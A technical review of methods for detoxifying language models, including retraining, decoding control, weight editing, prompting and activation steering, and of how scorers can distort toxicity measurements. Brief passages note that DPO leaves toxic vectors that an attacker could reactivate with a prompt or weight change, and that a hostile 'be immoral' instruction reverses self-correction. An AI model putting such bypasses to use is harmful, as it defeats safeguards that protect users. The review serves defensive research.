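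These results come from news comments and may not apply fully to model output. In a set of conversations between people and chatbots, Haiku flagged safe turns with a second-person word about as often as those without one, though it flagged safe turns with three or more such words more often. If the news-comment rates did apply, the effect on measured toxicity could be large. Suppose a model writes only harmless text, and steering cuts the share of outputs with four or more second-person words from 50% to 10%, while all other outputs have none. The share that Haiku flags would fall from about 32% to 16%, even though the text was harmless before steering.

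### What good practice now requires

The scorer should have a fixed version. This means publishing the exact version of the weights and the threshold for an open classifier, and also the full prompt and settings for a language model judge. Hartmann and colleagues advise against relying on closed services for new projects because the provider can change or withdraw them. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend publishing the continuations with their scores and the date of scoring, so that others can rescore the same text.

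A second scorer should not be used to choose the prompts, train the method or set its strength, and it should be trained on different data from the first. Detoxify is therefore a poor check on a method built with Perspective, and a classifier trained on DynaHate would be better. If only one of the two scorers shows an improvement, the researcher has to read the continuations to find out why.

Neither step can reveal an error that both scorers share. For that, people need to label a random sample of continuations from each version of the model, including ones that the classifier considers harmless. They shouldn't know which version wrote what, and several people should label each text, given how far Vidgen and colleagues' annotators differed. The labels can then correct the classifier's result:

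Corrected toxic fraction = classifier's fraction on all continuations + (human fraction − classifier's fraction) on the labelled sample

In the earlier example, the intervention that only softened the wording lowered the measured toxic fraction from 20% to 12%. Correcting the 12% with human labels would raise it by about 8 points, so the apparent improvement would disappear. With 500 labelled continuations per version, each from a different prompt, the corrected difference would have a 95% interval of about ±4 points. With 100 per version, the interval would be about ±9.5 points, barely narrow enough to distinguish this intervention from the one that halved toxicity.

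## How do retraining, word-choice control and weight editing reduce toxicity?

A developer who wants less toxic continuations can train the model further, control its word choice, edit its weights or tell it to be polite. Researchers compare steering with these methods, many of which they first tried on GPT-2. The GPT-2 results show how the methods work and how they ranked in 2020, but current models can respond quite differently.

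### Training on cleaner text

Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's training on about 150,000 web documents that had scored as non-toxic. The model still learned by predicting the next token, so training shifted its weights towards non-toxic text without slowing the finished model. Its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.75 to 0.57 on toxic prompts and from 0.51 to 0.37 on non-toxic ones. However, for 59% of toxic prompts, at least one of its 25 continuations was still toxic.

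A variant kept the toxic documents but started each document with a marker labeling it toxic or non-toxic. The researchers then started every prompt with the non-toxic marker. This barely helped, with a score of 0.73. A single marker may have little effect when a dozen abusive words follow it.

Dropping toxic documents also discards whatever else they contain, including harmless dialect text that the classifier misjudges. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, rewrite the documents instead. A Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters receives each hateful text and an instruction to remove the toxicity but keep the meaning. A smaller Qwen model, trained on the hateful texts, runs alongside it. When the small model favours a word much more than the large one does, the method makes that word less likely. It produces several rewrites and keeps the one with the highest

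Score = λ(1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ)(similarity to the original)

where λ is 0.5. Shao and colleagues then trained four open base models, released between 2019 and 2023, on the rewritten texts and tested them on prompts from ToxiGen. For the kinds of hate that the training texts covered, LLaMA2-7B's toxicity probability fell from 0.59 to 0.16 and GPT2-XL's from 0.54 to 0.18. (The paper's abstract puts GPT2-XL's starting point at 0.42, but that is the score of two rival methods.) The small hateful model did much of the work. When the researchers left it out and relied on the instruction to rewrite, GPT2-XL's toxicity probability was still 0.48.

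The method made LLaMA2-7B's writing considerably less fluent and more repetitive, with perplexity rising from 7.46 to 18.42 and distinct-2 falling from 0.41 to 0.21. The study also used Detoxify both to help choose the rewrites and to score the results. All four models had already completed their original training on text that the method had not rewritten, although Shao and colleagues present the method as removing toxicity at its source. Testing that idea would mean training a model from scratch on a rewritten corpus.

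### Changing the odds of each word

Other methods leave the weights alone and adjust the model's word probabilities before the software picks a word. The simplest is a word filter, which sets the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swear words to zero. In the 2020 tests, it lowered GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.75 to 0.68. GPT-2 still wrote something toxic for 81% of those prompts, compared with 88% without the filter, because plenty of abuse, such as "They ruin every street they live on", uses only ordinary words.

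A filter treats a word the same way in every sentence. DExperts, a method from 2021, takes the context into account by consulting two more language models. Developers train one, the expert, on non-toxic text and the other, the anti-expert, on toxic text. For each possible next word w, the method computes

Score(w) = log P_base(w) + α [log P_expert(w) − log P_anti-expert(w)]

and converts the scores back into probabilities. This amounts to multiplying each base probability by (P_expert / P_anti-expert)^α and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. Suppose the prompt is the invented sentence about the new neighbours, which stops after "those people are all", and only three words can follow:

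| Next word | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Result with α = 1 | Result with α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiots | 50% | 10% | 40% | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| friendly | 30% | 40% | 20% | 61.5% | 77.7% |
| new | 20% | 50% | 40% | 25.6% | 20.2% |

The insult becomes less likely because the anti-expert gives it four times the probability that the expert does. Where the two models give the same probabilities, the base model's probabilities don't change. With a large α, however, a word that the base model rates as very unlikely can be chosen if the expert gives it a much higher probability than the anti-expert does. Contrastive decoding, a closely related method, guards against this by first dropping every word whose probability is below a set fraction of the top word's.

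The benefit of DExperts varies widely between models. When Shao and colleagues ran it to compare it with their own method, it lowered Falcon-7B's toxicity probability from 0.59 to 0.29, but Falcon's perplexity rose from 10.72 to 28.19. GPT2-XL's toxicity probability fell only from 0.54 to 0.48. The reduction was also small when Saglam and Kalogerias reran DExperts on GPT-2 Large.

PPLM, from 2020, adjusts the model's internal activations before picking each word. A toxicity classifier supplies a gradient, which indicates how to change the activations to make the text less toxic. Of all the methods that Gehman and colleagues tried, PPLM had the lowest expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts, at 0.52, but each continuation took 14 seconds instead of 0.2. At that speed, generating 25 continuations for every prompt in RealToxicityPrompts would have taken 401 days of computing instead of about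 six.

The researchers tested PPLM on 10,000 prompts with only 10 continuations each instead of 25, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one. PPLM's toxicity probability on toxic prompts was 0.49. With 25 continuations, it could have been between 0.49, if only the same prompts kept producing toxic text, and 0.81, if all prompts were equally likely to produce it. Retraining's 0.59 is within that range, so the 2020 results don't establish which method worked better.

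### Searching for a safer input

TIDE, the 2026 method by Saglam and Kalogerias, needs no training and no gradients from the model. It changes the prompt's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent its tokens at the model's input. Let X be the embeddings and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the continuation they produce. TIDE adds small random changes U₁ to U_N to the embeddings, generates a continuation for each altered version, and estimates which direction raises toxicity:

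g = (1/N) Σᵢ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ

Here μ sets the size of the random changes. If one change raises the score from 0.8 to 0.9 and another lowers it to 0.6, the estimate points towards the first and away from the second. TIDE moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the opposite direction and repeats the process until the continuation scores below 0.5 or ten rounds have passed. A limit keeps the embeddings from moving too far from the original prompt. The changes are so small that converting the altered embeddings back into text returns the same words.

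Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 2 2B as well as GPT-2 Large. On the challenging subset, Qwen3's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.341 to 0.144 with no loss of fluency. Llama's fell from 0.572 to 0.184, but its perplexity rose from 3.54 to 5.21. RAD, an older method that favours words a trained reward model rates as less toxic, did almost as well on Llama, reaching 0.194 at a perplexity of 5.19. Detoxify scored the same Llama outputs at 0.123 for TIDE and 0.127 for RAD. RAD took about 1 second per prompt and TIDE about 9, although TIDE finished half the prompts in 3.25 seconds or less.

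TIDE also has an advantage that has little to do with embeddings, because it keeps trying until the text passes the scorer. An obvious baseline would draw a new continuation whenever one fails, but none of the six methods in the comparison does this. At the low temperature of the main tests, redrawing would mostly return the same text, so changing the input probably helps there. The missing baseline matters more at temperature 1, where TIDE reduced GPT-2 Large's toxicity probability from 0.991 to zero. Each round of that test generated and scored 72 continuations (nine versions of the embeddings with eight continuations each), and the same number of redraws would give the baseline many chances to produce text that passes.

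The method has to feed embeddings into the model, and most commercial services accept only text, so in practice it suits open models. The paper, however, describes it as suitable for black-box models.

### Teaching a preference

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred and one not. For detoxification the preferred continuation, y⁺, is non-toxic and the other, y⁻, is toxic. The training minimises

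Loss = −log σ( β [ log(P_new(y⁺) / P_old(y⁺)) − log(P_new(y⁻) / P_old(y⁻)) ] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its old self. The loss falls as the new model makes the polite continuation more likely and the toxic one less likely, relative to the old model.

Training pairs usually come from people or a stronger model. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, have the model make its own. As the model writes, software checks for words that the model has previously flagged in its own output. When one appears, the model classifies the sentence as toxic or not, and rewrites it if it is toxic. The original and the rewrite become a training pair. They tested this on four chat models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, using ToxiGen prompts and Perspective API. After each model trained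 on its own pairs, the toxic fraction of output fell from 39.5% to 20.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 33.7% to 8.0% for Llama 3.2 3B. Training on human-written pairs reduced it to 27.8% and 16.3%, respectively.

Preference training made abusive responses rarer, but the worst ones were nearly as toxic as before. Llama 3.1's most toxic response scored 0.968 before training and 0.906 after, and the other models' worst responses also stayed above 0.9.

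According to Duan and colleagues' summary, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee et al., 2024) located vectors in the model's weights that promote toxic words and found that DPO trains the model to bypass these vectors but doesn't remove them. If so, an attacker can make the model produce toxic text again by finding a prompt or a small change to the weights that undoes the bypass.

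### Removing toxic directions from the weights

The obvious next step is to delete the toxic vectors, but this achieves little. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors stored in the weights:

Output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₖvₖ

The amounts m₁ to mₖ depend on the text so far. Duan and colleagues removed the 500 most toxic vectors from GPT-2 Medium and from a small Qwen3 model, and toxicity scores fell by only 0.08 and 0.04. They also found that some harmless-looking vectors promote swear words when their amounts are negative.

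Their explanation is that the remaining vectors can combine to have the same effect. For example, if the first of two coordinates measures toxicity, the vectors (0.3, 1) and (0.3, −1) each point mostly along the second, but their sum, (0.6, 0), points entirely in the toxic direction. A simpler possible explanation is that removing 500 vectors leaves many other toxic ones in place, since GPT-2 Medium has about 98,000 such vectors.

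Either way, it makes sense to remove a direction instead of individual vectors. In the toy example, setting the first coordinate to zero everywhere leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and no combination of these is toxic. For real weights W and a set of perpendicular toxic directions u₁ to uᵣ, each of length 1, the edit is

W_new = (I − Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ) W

where I is the identity matrix. ProFS, published in 2025, finds separate toxic directions for each layer by comparing the model's internal response to toxic and non-toxic sentences. GLOSS, the method of Duan and colleagues, pools the candidates from all layers. It ranks each candidate by how many of the words it promotes appear on a list of bad words, and combines the highest-ranked ones into a single set that it removes from many layers. It needs 500 sentence pairs and no retraining.

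Duan and colleagues compared the methods on the challenging subset, using Detoxify to score the first ten tokens of each continuation. These are average toxicity scores for base models:

| Method | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.452 | 0.469 | 0.427 | 0.424 |
| Safety instruction | 0.343 | 0.423 | 0.359 | 0.395 |
| Self-examination | 0.243 | 0.242 | 0.248 | 0.276 |
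| DPO | 0.392 | 0.292 | 0.275 | 0.291 |
| ProFS | 0.317 | 0.227 | 0.296 | 0.231 |
| GLOSS | 0.253 | 0.214 | 0.245 | 0.228 |

GLOSS roughly halved toxicity on all four models and beat DPO on each of them, although DPO used four times as many training pairs. The perplexity of ordinary text rose by 5% to 15%. When the researchers instead removed the same number of random directions from Qwen3 8B, toxicity stayed at 0.462 and perplexity rose more than with GLOSS, which supports the idea that the specific directions GLOSS removes matter.

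The edit leaves more than half of the measured toxicity in place on three of the four models. It also uses a list of bad words to find its directions, and Detoxify's scores rise sharply with swearing, so the results provide little evidence about politely worded hate. Duan and colleagues note that another toxicity signal could replace the list.

Weight edits don't work equally well on every model. In *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ProFS, which they call DETOX, as a baseline for their own method, which changes activations. On the challenging subset, with 20-token continuations, ProFS cut average toxicity by 55% on GPT-2 Medium, 31% on Mistral 7B and 17% on GPT-J. EigenShift, another weight edit, also cut toxicity by 31% on Mistral but didn't reduce it on GPT-2 Medium. ProFS was therefore clearly the better choice for GPT-2 Medium, but on Mistral its only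 advantage was fluency.

### Asking the model to behave

The safety instruction in the table above is a sentence placed before the prompt that tells the model to be a responsible assistant and avoid harmful or offensive content. It lowered toxicity by 7% to 24%. On Qwen3 8B it reduced toxicity more than DPO did, though DPO did better on that model with prompts from PolygloToxicityPrompts.

A base model, though, continues an instruction like any other text. Chat models can respond much more strongly. In the system prompt experiment by Kini and colleagues, forbidding toxic content removed most of Qwen3 4B Instruct's toxic replies but only about a quarter of Qwen2.5 7B's. A plain instruction is therefore a strong baseline when the model follows instructions well and the person running the service controls the prompt. It takes almost no effort to add, though it is also the easiest safeguard to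 remove. A paper that tests steering on a chat model without trying an instruction may credit steering with a gain that one sentence could have produced.

In self-examination, the model checks its own continuation and tries again up to three times if it judges the text harmful. If the retries also fail, it refuses to answer. This method is close to the redrawing that Saglam and Kalogerias left out of their comparison. It beat GLOSS on Qwen3 8B and was about level with it on Llama, without changing the weights. Some of that success may come from refusals, which contain no abuse but also don't continue the text.

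A model can also revise its answer when asked. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested a version of Zephyr 7B, a model trained to follow instructions, on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. They asked it to correct itself for ten rounds, using general requests that didn't point out what was wrong. Toxicity fell and levelled off after about six rounds on average. They also measured how closely the model's activations matched a direction associated with non-toxic text. Polite requests moved the activations towards that direction, but an instruction to be immoral, inserted in the second, fifth or eighth round, immediately moved them back, however many polite rounds had come before. The improvement therefore depends on every instruction in the conversation, including any that a hostile user adds.

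### What each method requires

The times in this table come from different years, models and machines, so they indicate only the rough scale of the cost.

| Method | Preparation | Classifier or other scorer | Access to the model | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic retraining | further training on about 150,000 documents | to sort the documents | weights | none |
| Training on rewritten text | rewriting the texts, then further training | to choose the rewrites | weights | none |
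| Word filter | a list of words | none | next-word probabilities | almost none |
| DExperts | training two extra models | none | next-word probabilities | two extra models run at every word |
| RAD | training a reward model | the reward model, at every word | next-word probabilities | about 1 second per prompt |
| PPLM | training a classifier | the classifier, at every word | activations and gradients | 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2 |
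| TIDE | tuning a few settings | any scorer, many times per prompt | input embeddings | 3 to 9 seconds per prompt |
| DPO | training on about 2,000 pairs | none, if the pairs already exist | weights | none |
| GLOSS | analysing 500 pairs, no retraining | a list of bad words | weights and activations | none |
| Safety instruction | none | none | prompt | a few more tokens to read |
| Self-examination | none | the model itself | prompt | a check of each continuation and up to three new attempts |
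| Repeated self-correction | none | none | prompt | about six rounds of rewriting |

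## How does a steering vector reduce toxicity, and by how much?

Steering changes the numbers a language model computes while it writes, without changing the prompt or the weights. The model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small) called an activation. If toxic text shifts these activations in a consistent direction, shifting them the opposite way should make toxic words less likely.

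### From two sets of text to one vector

A researcher runs the unmodified model on a set of toxic texts and a set of non-toxic ones, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = mean activation on toxic text − mean activation on non-toxic text

While the model writes, software replaces each activation h at that layer with

h′ = h − αv

and the remaining layers carry on from there. The strength α is the researcher's choice. At α = 1, the average toxic activation moves exactly to the average non-toxic one. (Many papers define v the other way round and add it, which comes to the same thing.)

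Suppose an activation had only two numbers, the first rising with toxicity and the second depending on the topic. If v is (1, 0) and α is 1.5, steering subtracts 1.5 from the first number. An activation of (2, 1) from a toxic passage becomes (0.5, 1), which is much less toxic and still on topic. But a harmless activation of (0.2, 1) becomes (−1.3, 1). The later layers may never have received such a value in training, so the model may continue a harmless passage oddly. Some methods therefore steer only selected tokens.

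Another option is to project the direction out. If u is the toxic direction with length 1, then

h′ = h − (h·u)u

Both activations become (0, 1), and the harmless one has moved by only 0.2. However, projection erases the gap of 1.8 between the two activations, which subtraction would preserve, so the later layers can no longer use this direction to tell abuse from ordinary text. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, warn that a model without this distinction could even write toxic text more often. This does not always happen, since the weight edits described in the previous section do something close to projection and still roughly halved toxicity. Zero may also not be a neutral value. If the first number averages 3 in ordinary text, setting it to zero is a large change.

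At the last layer, the effect on word choice is easy to calculate. The model scores each word w by multiplying h with a vector e_w that belongs to that word. Ignoring a normalisation step, subtracting αv multiplies the word's probability by

exp(−α v·e_w)

before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. With a fixed strength, this factor is the same in every sentence, so steering at the last layer resembles a softer version of the word filter. At an earlier layer, the rest of the model still has to process the shifted activation, so the effect can depend more on context.

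### Which texts to compare

The steering vector v is the difference between the average activations on toxic and non-toxic texts, so it includes everything that differs on average between the two sets. Suppose 80% of the toxic texts contain swearing and 20% attack a group, compared with 2% for each in the non-toxic set. If both properties shift activations by the same amount, each in its own direction, v will contain 0.78 of the swearing direction and only 0.18 of the group-hatred direction. Subtracting v would then suppress swearing more than four times as strongly as group hatred.

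Researchers often choose the examples in the two sets by classifier score. Fereidouni and colleagues counted RealToxicityPrompts items as toxic if they scored 0.5 or above and as non-toxic if they scored below 0.2. In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) used prompts scoring at least 0.8 for the toxic set and at most 0.1 for the non-toxic set.

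The wider gap between the cut-offs leaves out doubtful cases, so fewer texts end up in the wrong set. But prompts with very high scores tend to be crude, which probably tilts the vector further towards swearing. Polite contempt that scores below 0.1 goes into the non-toxic set, and steering then moves the model towards an average that includes it. Human labels make the cut-offs unnecessary, but they don't make the two sets alike in mood or topic.

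### One pair of words

ActAdd, an early steering method, computes its vector from a pair of prompts instead of a collection of texts. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. This affects later tokens because the model uses the activations at earlier positions to generate them.

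They tested ActAdd on random samples of 1,000 RealToxicityPrompts items, scored by Perspective API. Relevance here is the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and of the continuation:

| Model and method | Mean toxicity | Perplexity | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, unsteered | 0.134 | 8.9 | 0.369 |
| OPT, written instruction | 0.200 | 54.3 | 0.294 |
| OPT, ActAdd | 0.112 | 13.8 | 0.329 |
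| Llama 3, unsteered | 0.114 | 6.3 | 0.391 |
| Llama 3, ActAdd | 0.108 | 6.7 | 0.365 |

Toxicity fell by 16% on OPT, an open base model with 6.7 billion parameters, and by 5% on Llama 3 8B. Both models' continuations also became less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

The OPT result is less reliable than the Llama 3 result. Turner and colleagues sampled only from the most likely words, those making up 30% of the probability, and penalised repetition. They took several comparison figures, probably including the one for unsteered OPT, from a 2023 study that did neither, so some of the 16% improvement could come from the sampling settings. Llama 3 did not exist when that study appeared, so both Llama 3 rows must come from new runs. The gain on Llama 3 was 0.006.

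### The mean-centring experiment

Many styles of writing, unlike "love", have no obvious opposite, so Jorgensen and colleagues wanted to build a vector from a single set of examples. This is difficult because a model's activations usually share a large offset from zero. Suppose ordinary text averages (10, 4) and loving text averages (9, 4). The two averages point in almost the same direction. Subtracting the ordinary average from the loving one leaves (−1, 0), which contains only what is distinctive about loving text. Jorgensen and colleagues call this subtraction mean-centring.

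A side experiment with stories shows why centring matters. It identified the words closest to GPT-2 XL's average activation for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories. Without centring, all three genres had the same top five words, starting with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". With centring, the fantasy list started with "enchanted" and "mystical".

For the toxicity test, GPT-2 Small continued the first halves of 95 toxic Jigsaw comments under five conditions:

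- no steering
- ActAdd, with "Love" and "Hate"
- a centred vector from Jigsaw comments that had scored zero for every kind of toxicity
- a centred vector from 500 short loving texts written by GPT-3.5
- the average activation on the same loving texts, without centring

The researchers centred the vectors by subtracting the average activation on about 200 web documents like those in GPT-2's training data. They added each vector to the last token at a single layer. They tried a range of strengths and kept those that gave the lowest toxicity: 65 for the loving texts, 80 for the non-toxic comments and 5 for ActAdd.

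The centred loving vector produced the least toxic continuations, clearly less toxic than those from its uncentred version. It also raised positive sentiment the most, as measured by a second classifier. The vector from non-toxic comments lowered toxicity without making the text much more positive.

The comparison between centred and uncentred vectors is good evidence for centring, because both use the same texts. The evidence that steering reduces toxicity is weaker. The non-toxic steering set, the prompts and the scorer's training data all come from Jigsaw's comments, so the vector made from that set may partly move GPT-2 towards the style of comment that the scorer learned to rate as harmless. The loving texts come from a different source, but their vector also changes the mood.

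Choosing the steering strength by toxicity alone can also favor a strength that lowers toxicity by damaging the text, and Jorgensen and colleagues didn't measure fluency. In their printed examples, the loving vector makes GPT-2 write about wives, mothers and endless love regardless of the comment's topic, and ActAdd's continuations are barely grammatical.

Another weakness of their measure is that it averages the logarithm of each toxicity score, so a fall from 0.01 to 0.0001 counts as much as a fall from 1 to 0.01. A vector could therefore do well by lowering the scores of continuations that were already harmless, without preventing any toxic ones.

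### Turning down neurons

AurA, the method in *Whispering Experts*, multiplies activations instead of subtracting from them. It treats each neuron, here a single number computed in one of the model's layers, as a toxicity detector. The researchers recorded each neuron's highest value on 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic Jigsaw sentences, and calculated how well that value separated the two groups. If a neuron's AUC is above 0.5, AurA multiplies its output by

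2(1 − AUC)

A neuron with an AUC of 0.5 detects toxic text no better than chance and keeps its full output. At an AUC of 0.75 its output is halved, and at 1 it is reduced to zero. In the earlier example, multiplying the first number by 0.5 would move (2, 1) to (1, 1) but (0.2, 1) only to (0.1, 1), so harmless text changes little. A developer has no strength setting to tune and can write the factors permanently into the weights.

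In the best-known result, AurA reduced the probability of toxicity on Mistral 7B 2.2-fold, from 0.380 to 0.173, across prompts that were mostly non-toxic. The probability fell 1.5-fold on toxic prompts, from 0.738 to 0.486, and 3.2-fold on non-toxic ones. Part of this gap comes from the measure, which understates improvement when toxicity is common. If all prompts of a type were alike, the rate of toxic continuations would have fallen about 2-fold on toxic prompts and 3.6-fold on non-toxic ones. AurA therefore seems to work less well on the prompts that most resemble hateful input. On GPT2-XL, the overall reduction was only 1.3-fold.

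A simpler method, silencing a limited number of the most toxic neurons, did better than AurA on Mistral. It cut toxicity 3.7-fold and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text slightly less. However, it required a search for the right number of neurons, and its results were less consistent across models than AurA's, with a reduction of only about 1.1-fold on most of the others.

The researchers also tested AurA on Falcon-7B-instruct with instructions placed before the prompt. Polite instructions alone reduced toxicity 1.28-fold on average, and adding AurA increased the reduction to 2.35-fold. Hostile instructions alone increased toxicity 1.58-fold. AurA halved toxicity under these hostile instructions, bringing it on average slightly below that of the original model without any instruction. AurA failed against some instructions that asked the model to be unethical and foolish, and the researchers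 suggest that the Jigsaw sentences may not cover those ideas.

### Matching the spread, or aiming at a target

Subtracting the same vector everywhere has a mathematical justification. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues prove that shifting toxic activations by the difference between the toxic and non-toxic means is the smallest change, in average squared distance, that makes the two means equal. No linear classifier can then tell the two groups apart better than chance.

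Matching means can still leave extreme cases behind. Suppose toxic activations average 2 on the toxic direction with a standard deviation of 1, and non-toxic ones average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4. A strongly toxic activation of 4 shifts to 2.2, which is still far outside the normal range for non-toxic text. A method that matches the spread as well uses

h′ = m_N + (s_N / s_T)(h − m_T)

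where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the non-toxic (N) and toxic (T) groups. This moves 4 to 1.0. The full method does the same in all dimensions at once, using covariance matrices. It is an affine transformation, one that combines stretching or rotating with a shift.

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues tested both versions on GPT-2 Large, with 10,000 non-toxic prompts and 25 continuations of each. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.39 to 0.33 with the shift alone and to 0.29 when the spread was also matched, while perplexity rose from 24.7 to 28.0 and 30.7 respectively. DExperts, whose figures they took from an earlier paper, did better on both measures, with toxicity of 0.21 and perplexity of 27.2, but it needs two extra models. The researchers fitted the vectors to the last token of whole sentences but applied them at every generation step, and they suggest that this mismatch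 may have made the vectors less effective.

The method of Skifstad and colleagues instead moves activations toward a set target. At each layer, it measures how far the activation lies along the direction from toxic to non-toxic and corrects the difference from the target. With a target of −0.5 on the toxic direction, (2, 1) and (0.2, 1) would both end at (−0.5, 1), after pushes of 2.5 and 0.7.

A push at one layer also changes what every later layer receives. Skifstad and colleagues approximate each layer as a linear system,

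δₖ₊₁ ≈ Aₖδₖ + uₖ

where δₖ is the deviation from a reference activation at layer k, uₖ is the push, and Aₖ describes how that layer passes deviations on. Control engineers have a standard solution for such systems, the linear quadratic regulator, which finds the pushes that minimise a weighted sum of squared misses and squared pushes. The researchers calculate the necessary matrices once, in advance, so the model only needs a few multiplications per layer while it writes.

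They compared methods on five runs of 1,000 random RealToxicityPrompts items. These are the toxic fractions according to a RoBERTa classifier:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 4.16% | 5.14% | 3.26% |
| ActAdd | 1.10% | 0.56% | 0.16% |
| Difference of means, added at every layer | 0.50% | 0.72% | 3.64% |
| Target, simple feedback | 0.80% | 0.66% | 0.60% |
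| Target, planned across layers | 0.18% | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Planning across layers gave the lowest toxicity on all three models, and the targets also worked on Qwen, where the plain difference of means failed. On Llama, toxic continuations fell from roughly 257 to 6 out of 5,000, about a 43-fold reduction. But if the classifier missed another 12 toxic continuations among the steered ones, the reduction would be 14-fold. The prompts are a random sample, so the result is weak evidence of how well steering works on the hardest ones.

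The less toxic text was also less fluent. On Gemma, the planned method raised perplexity from 8.95 to 12.26, while the difference of means lowered it slightly to 8.70. For Gemma, readers who care about fluency might reasonably prefer the simpler difference of means.

### Why the size of the effect varies so much

ActAdd lowered Llama 3 8B's toxicity by 5% in one study and by 89% in the other. The studies used different measures and sampling, but the gap is probably mainly due to how strongly each study steered the model. In the second study, ActAdd also reduced Llama's general ability, lowering its score on the MMLU exam from 66% to 48%.

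The rankings of methods can also change. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports that its own method, PID-AcT, reduced toxicity more than the difference of means on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. When Skifstad and colleagues reran both, PID-AcT did worse than the difference of means on Gemma (0.86% against 0.50%) and about as well on Llama.

A percentage reduction in toxicity means little unless the steering strength is also given. In *One Vector or Many?*, a plain difference-of-means vector at a single layer removed 76–85% of the measured toxicity on two small models, at three times the natural strength of α = 1. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing methods along the whole trade-off curve.

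### Different vectors for different kinds of abuse

A steering vector built from all toxic comments together mainly reflects the most common kind of toxicity. In *DAPI*, Cho, Kim and Ko (2025) used 15,294 toxic comments from the Jigsaw collection. Of these, 8,449 are labeled as obscene and 7,877 as insults, but only 1,405 as identity attacks and 478 as threats. (A comment can have several labels.) Cho and colleagues trained a simple classifier to detect toxicity from GPT-2 Large's activations and used its weights as a steering vector. The words closest to this vector were all swear words.

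They then trained five vectors, one for each of these four kinds and one for toxic comments that fitted none. At each step, the method picks the vector most similar to the current text and subtracts it at the last layer. If none is similar, it does nothing. These are average Perspective scores on the challenging subset, grouped by each prompt's most prominent kind of toxicity and with the strength held fixed:

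| Kind of prompt | Unsteered | One vector | Five vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |
| Identity attack | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |

Average toxicity over the whole subset fell from 0.415 to 0.224 with one steering vector, and to 0.089, a 79% reduction, with five vectors and an adjustable strength. The single vector reduced toxicity by nearly half on obscene and insulting prompts but by only a third on identity attacks, the kind closest to hate speech. Five vectors reduced toxicity on identity attacks by 70%. On a second dataset, FairPrism, the five vectors reduced toxicity by only 37%.

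The words closest to the identity vector are mostly neutral names for gay and lesbian people. Subtracting the vector at the last layer directly lowers the chance that the model uses those words, which could lower the toxicity score even if the text is no less hostile. Cho and colleagues could test this by counting how often each version of the model names a group and having people judge only the continuations that name one.

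The fifth vector made a large difference. Without it, the method scored 0.274, worse than the single vector. The words closest to the fifth vector are swear words and expressions of disgust, so much of the reduction still seems to come from suppressing general crudeness. But human raters found the full method's continuations less toxic than those of every rival, and about as natural as unsteered GPT-2's. The naturalness ratings are better evidence of fluency than the almost unchanged perplexity, which Cho and colleagues measured on Wikipedia text.

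### Hatefulness, swearing, mood or topic?

A fall in toxicity doesn't show which property the vector changed. Swearing is the best-supported candidate, given the words closest to the vectors in *DAPI*. Mood is another, because the loving texts worked well in the mean-centring experiment. Evidence that steering reduces hatred itself is much weaker. *One Vector or Many?* also tested a more complex map, which pushes different tokens in different directions. On Granite, all three classifiers measured less toxicity with this map than with the plain difference of means. On Gemma, two did, but the one trained on ToxiGen, where most of the hate is implicit, did not.

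The simplest control is a random vector of the same length as v. If it lowers toxicity as much as v does, v is merely disrupting the model. In a similar check from *Whispering Experts*, turning down randomly chosen neurons made the text less predictable to the model but left toxicity almost unchanged, so general damage does not explain the paper's reduction in toxicity.

Comparing against a random vector doesn't rule out mood or topic as the cause. In a space of 768 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with any given direction, so a random vector does little to shift the text toward any particular mood or topic. A vector with a meaning unrelated to toxicity is a stricter control. Turner and colleagues built one for weddings, and it raised the share of GPT-2 XL's continuations that mention weddings from about 2% to over 90%. If the wedding vector lowered toxicity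 as much as "Love" minus "Hate" did, a change of subject could explain the effect.

To separate swearing from hatred, a researcher could build two vectors from matched texts. The first would use friendly messages that contain swear words and the same messages without them. The second would use polite contempt for a group and neutral statements about the same group. If v points mostly along the first vector, and steering with v leaves polite contempt as common as before, then v mainly suppresses swearing. A third vector, built from cheerful and gloomy texts without abuse, would help test whether v mainly changes mood.

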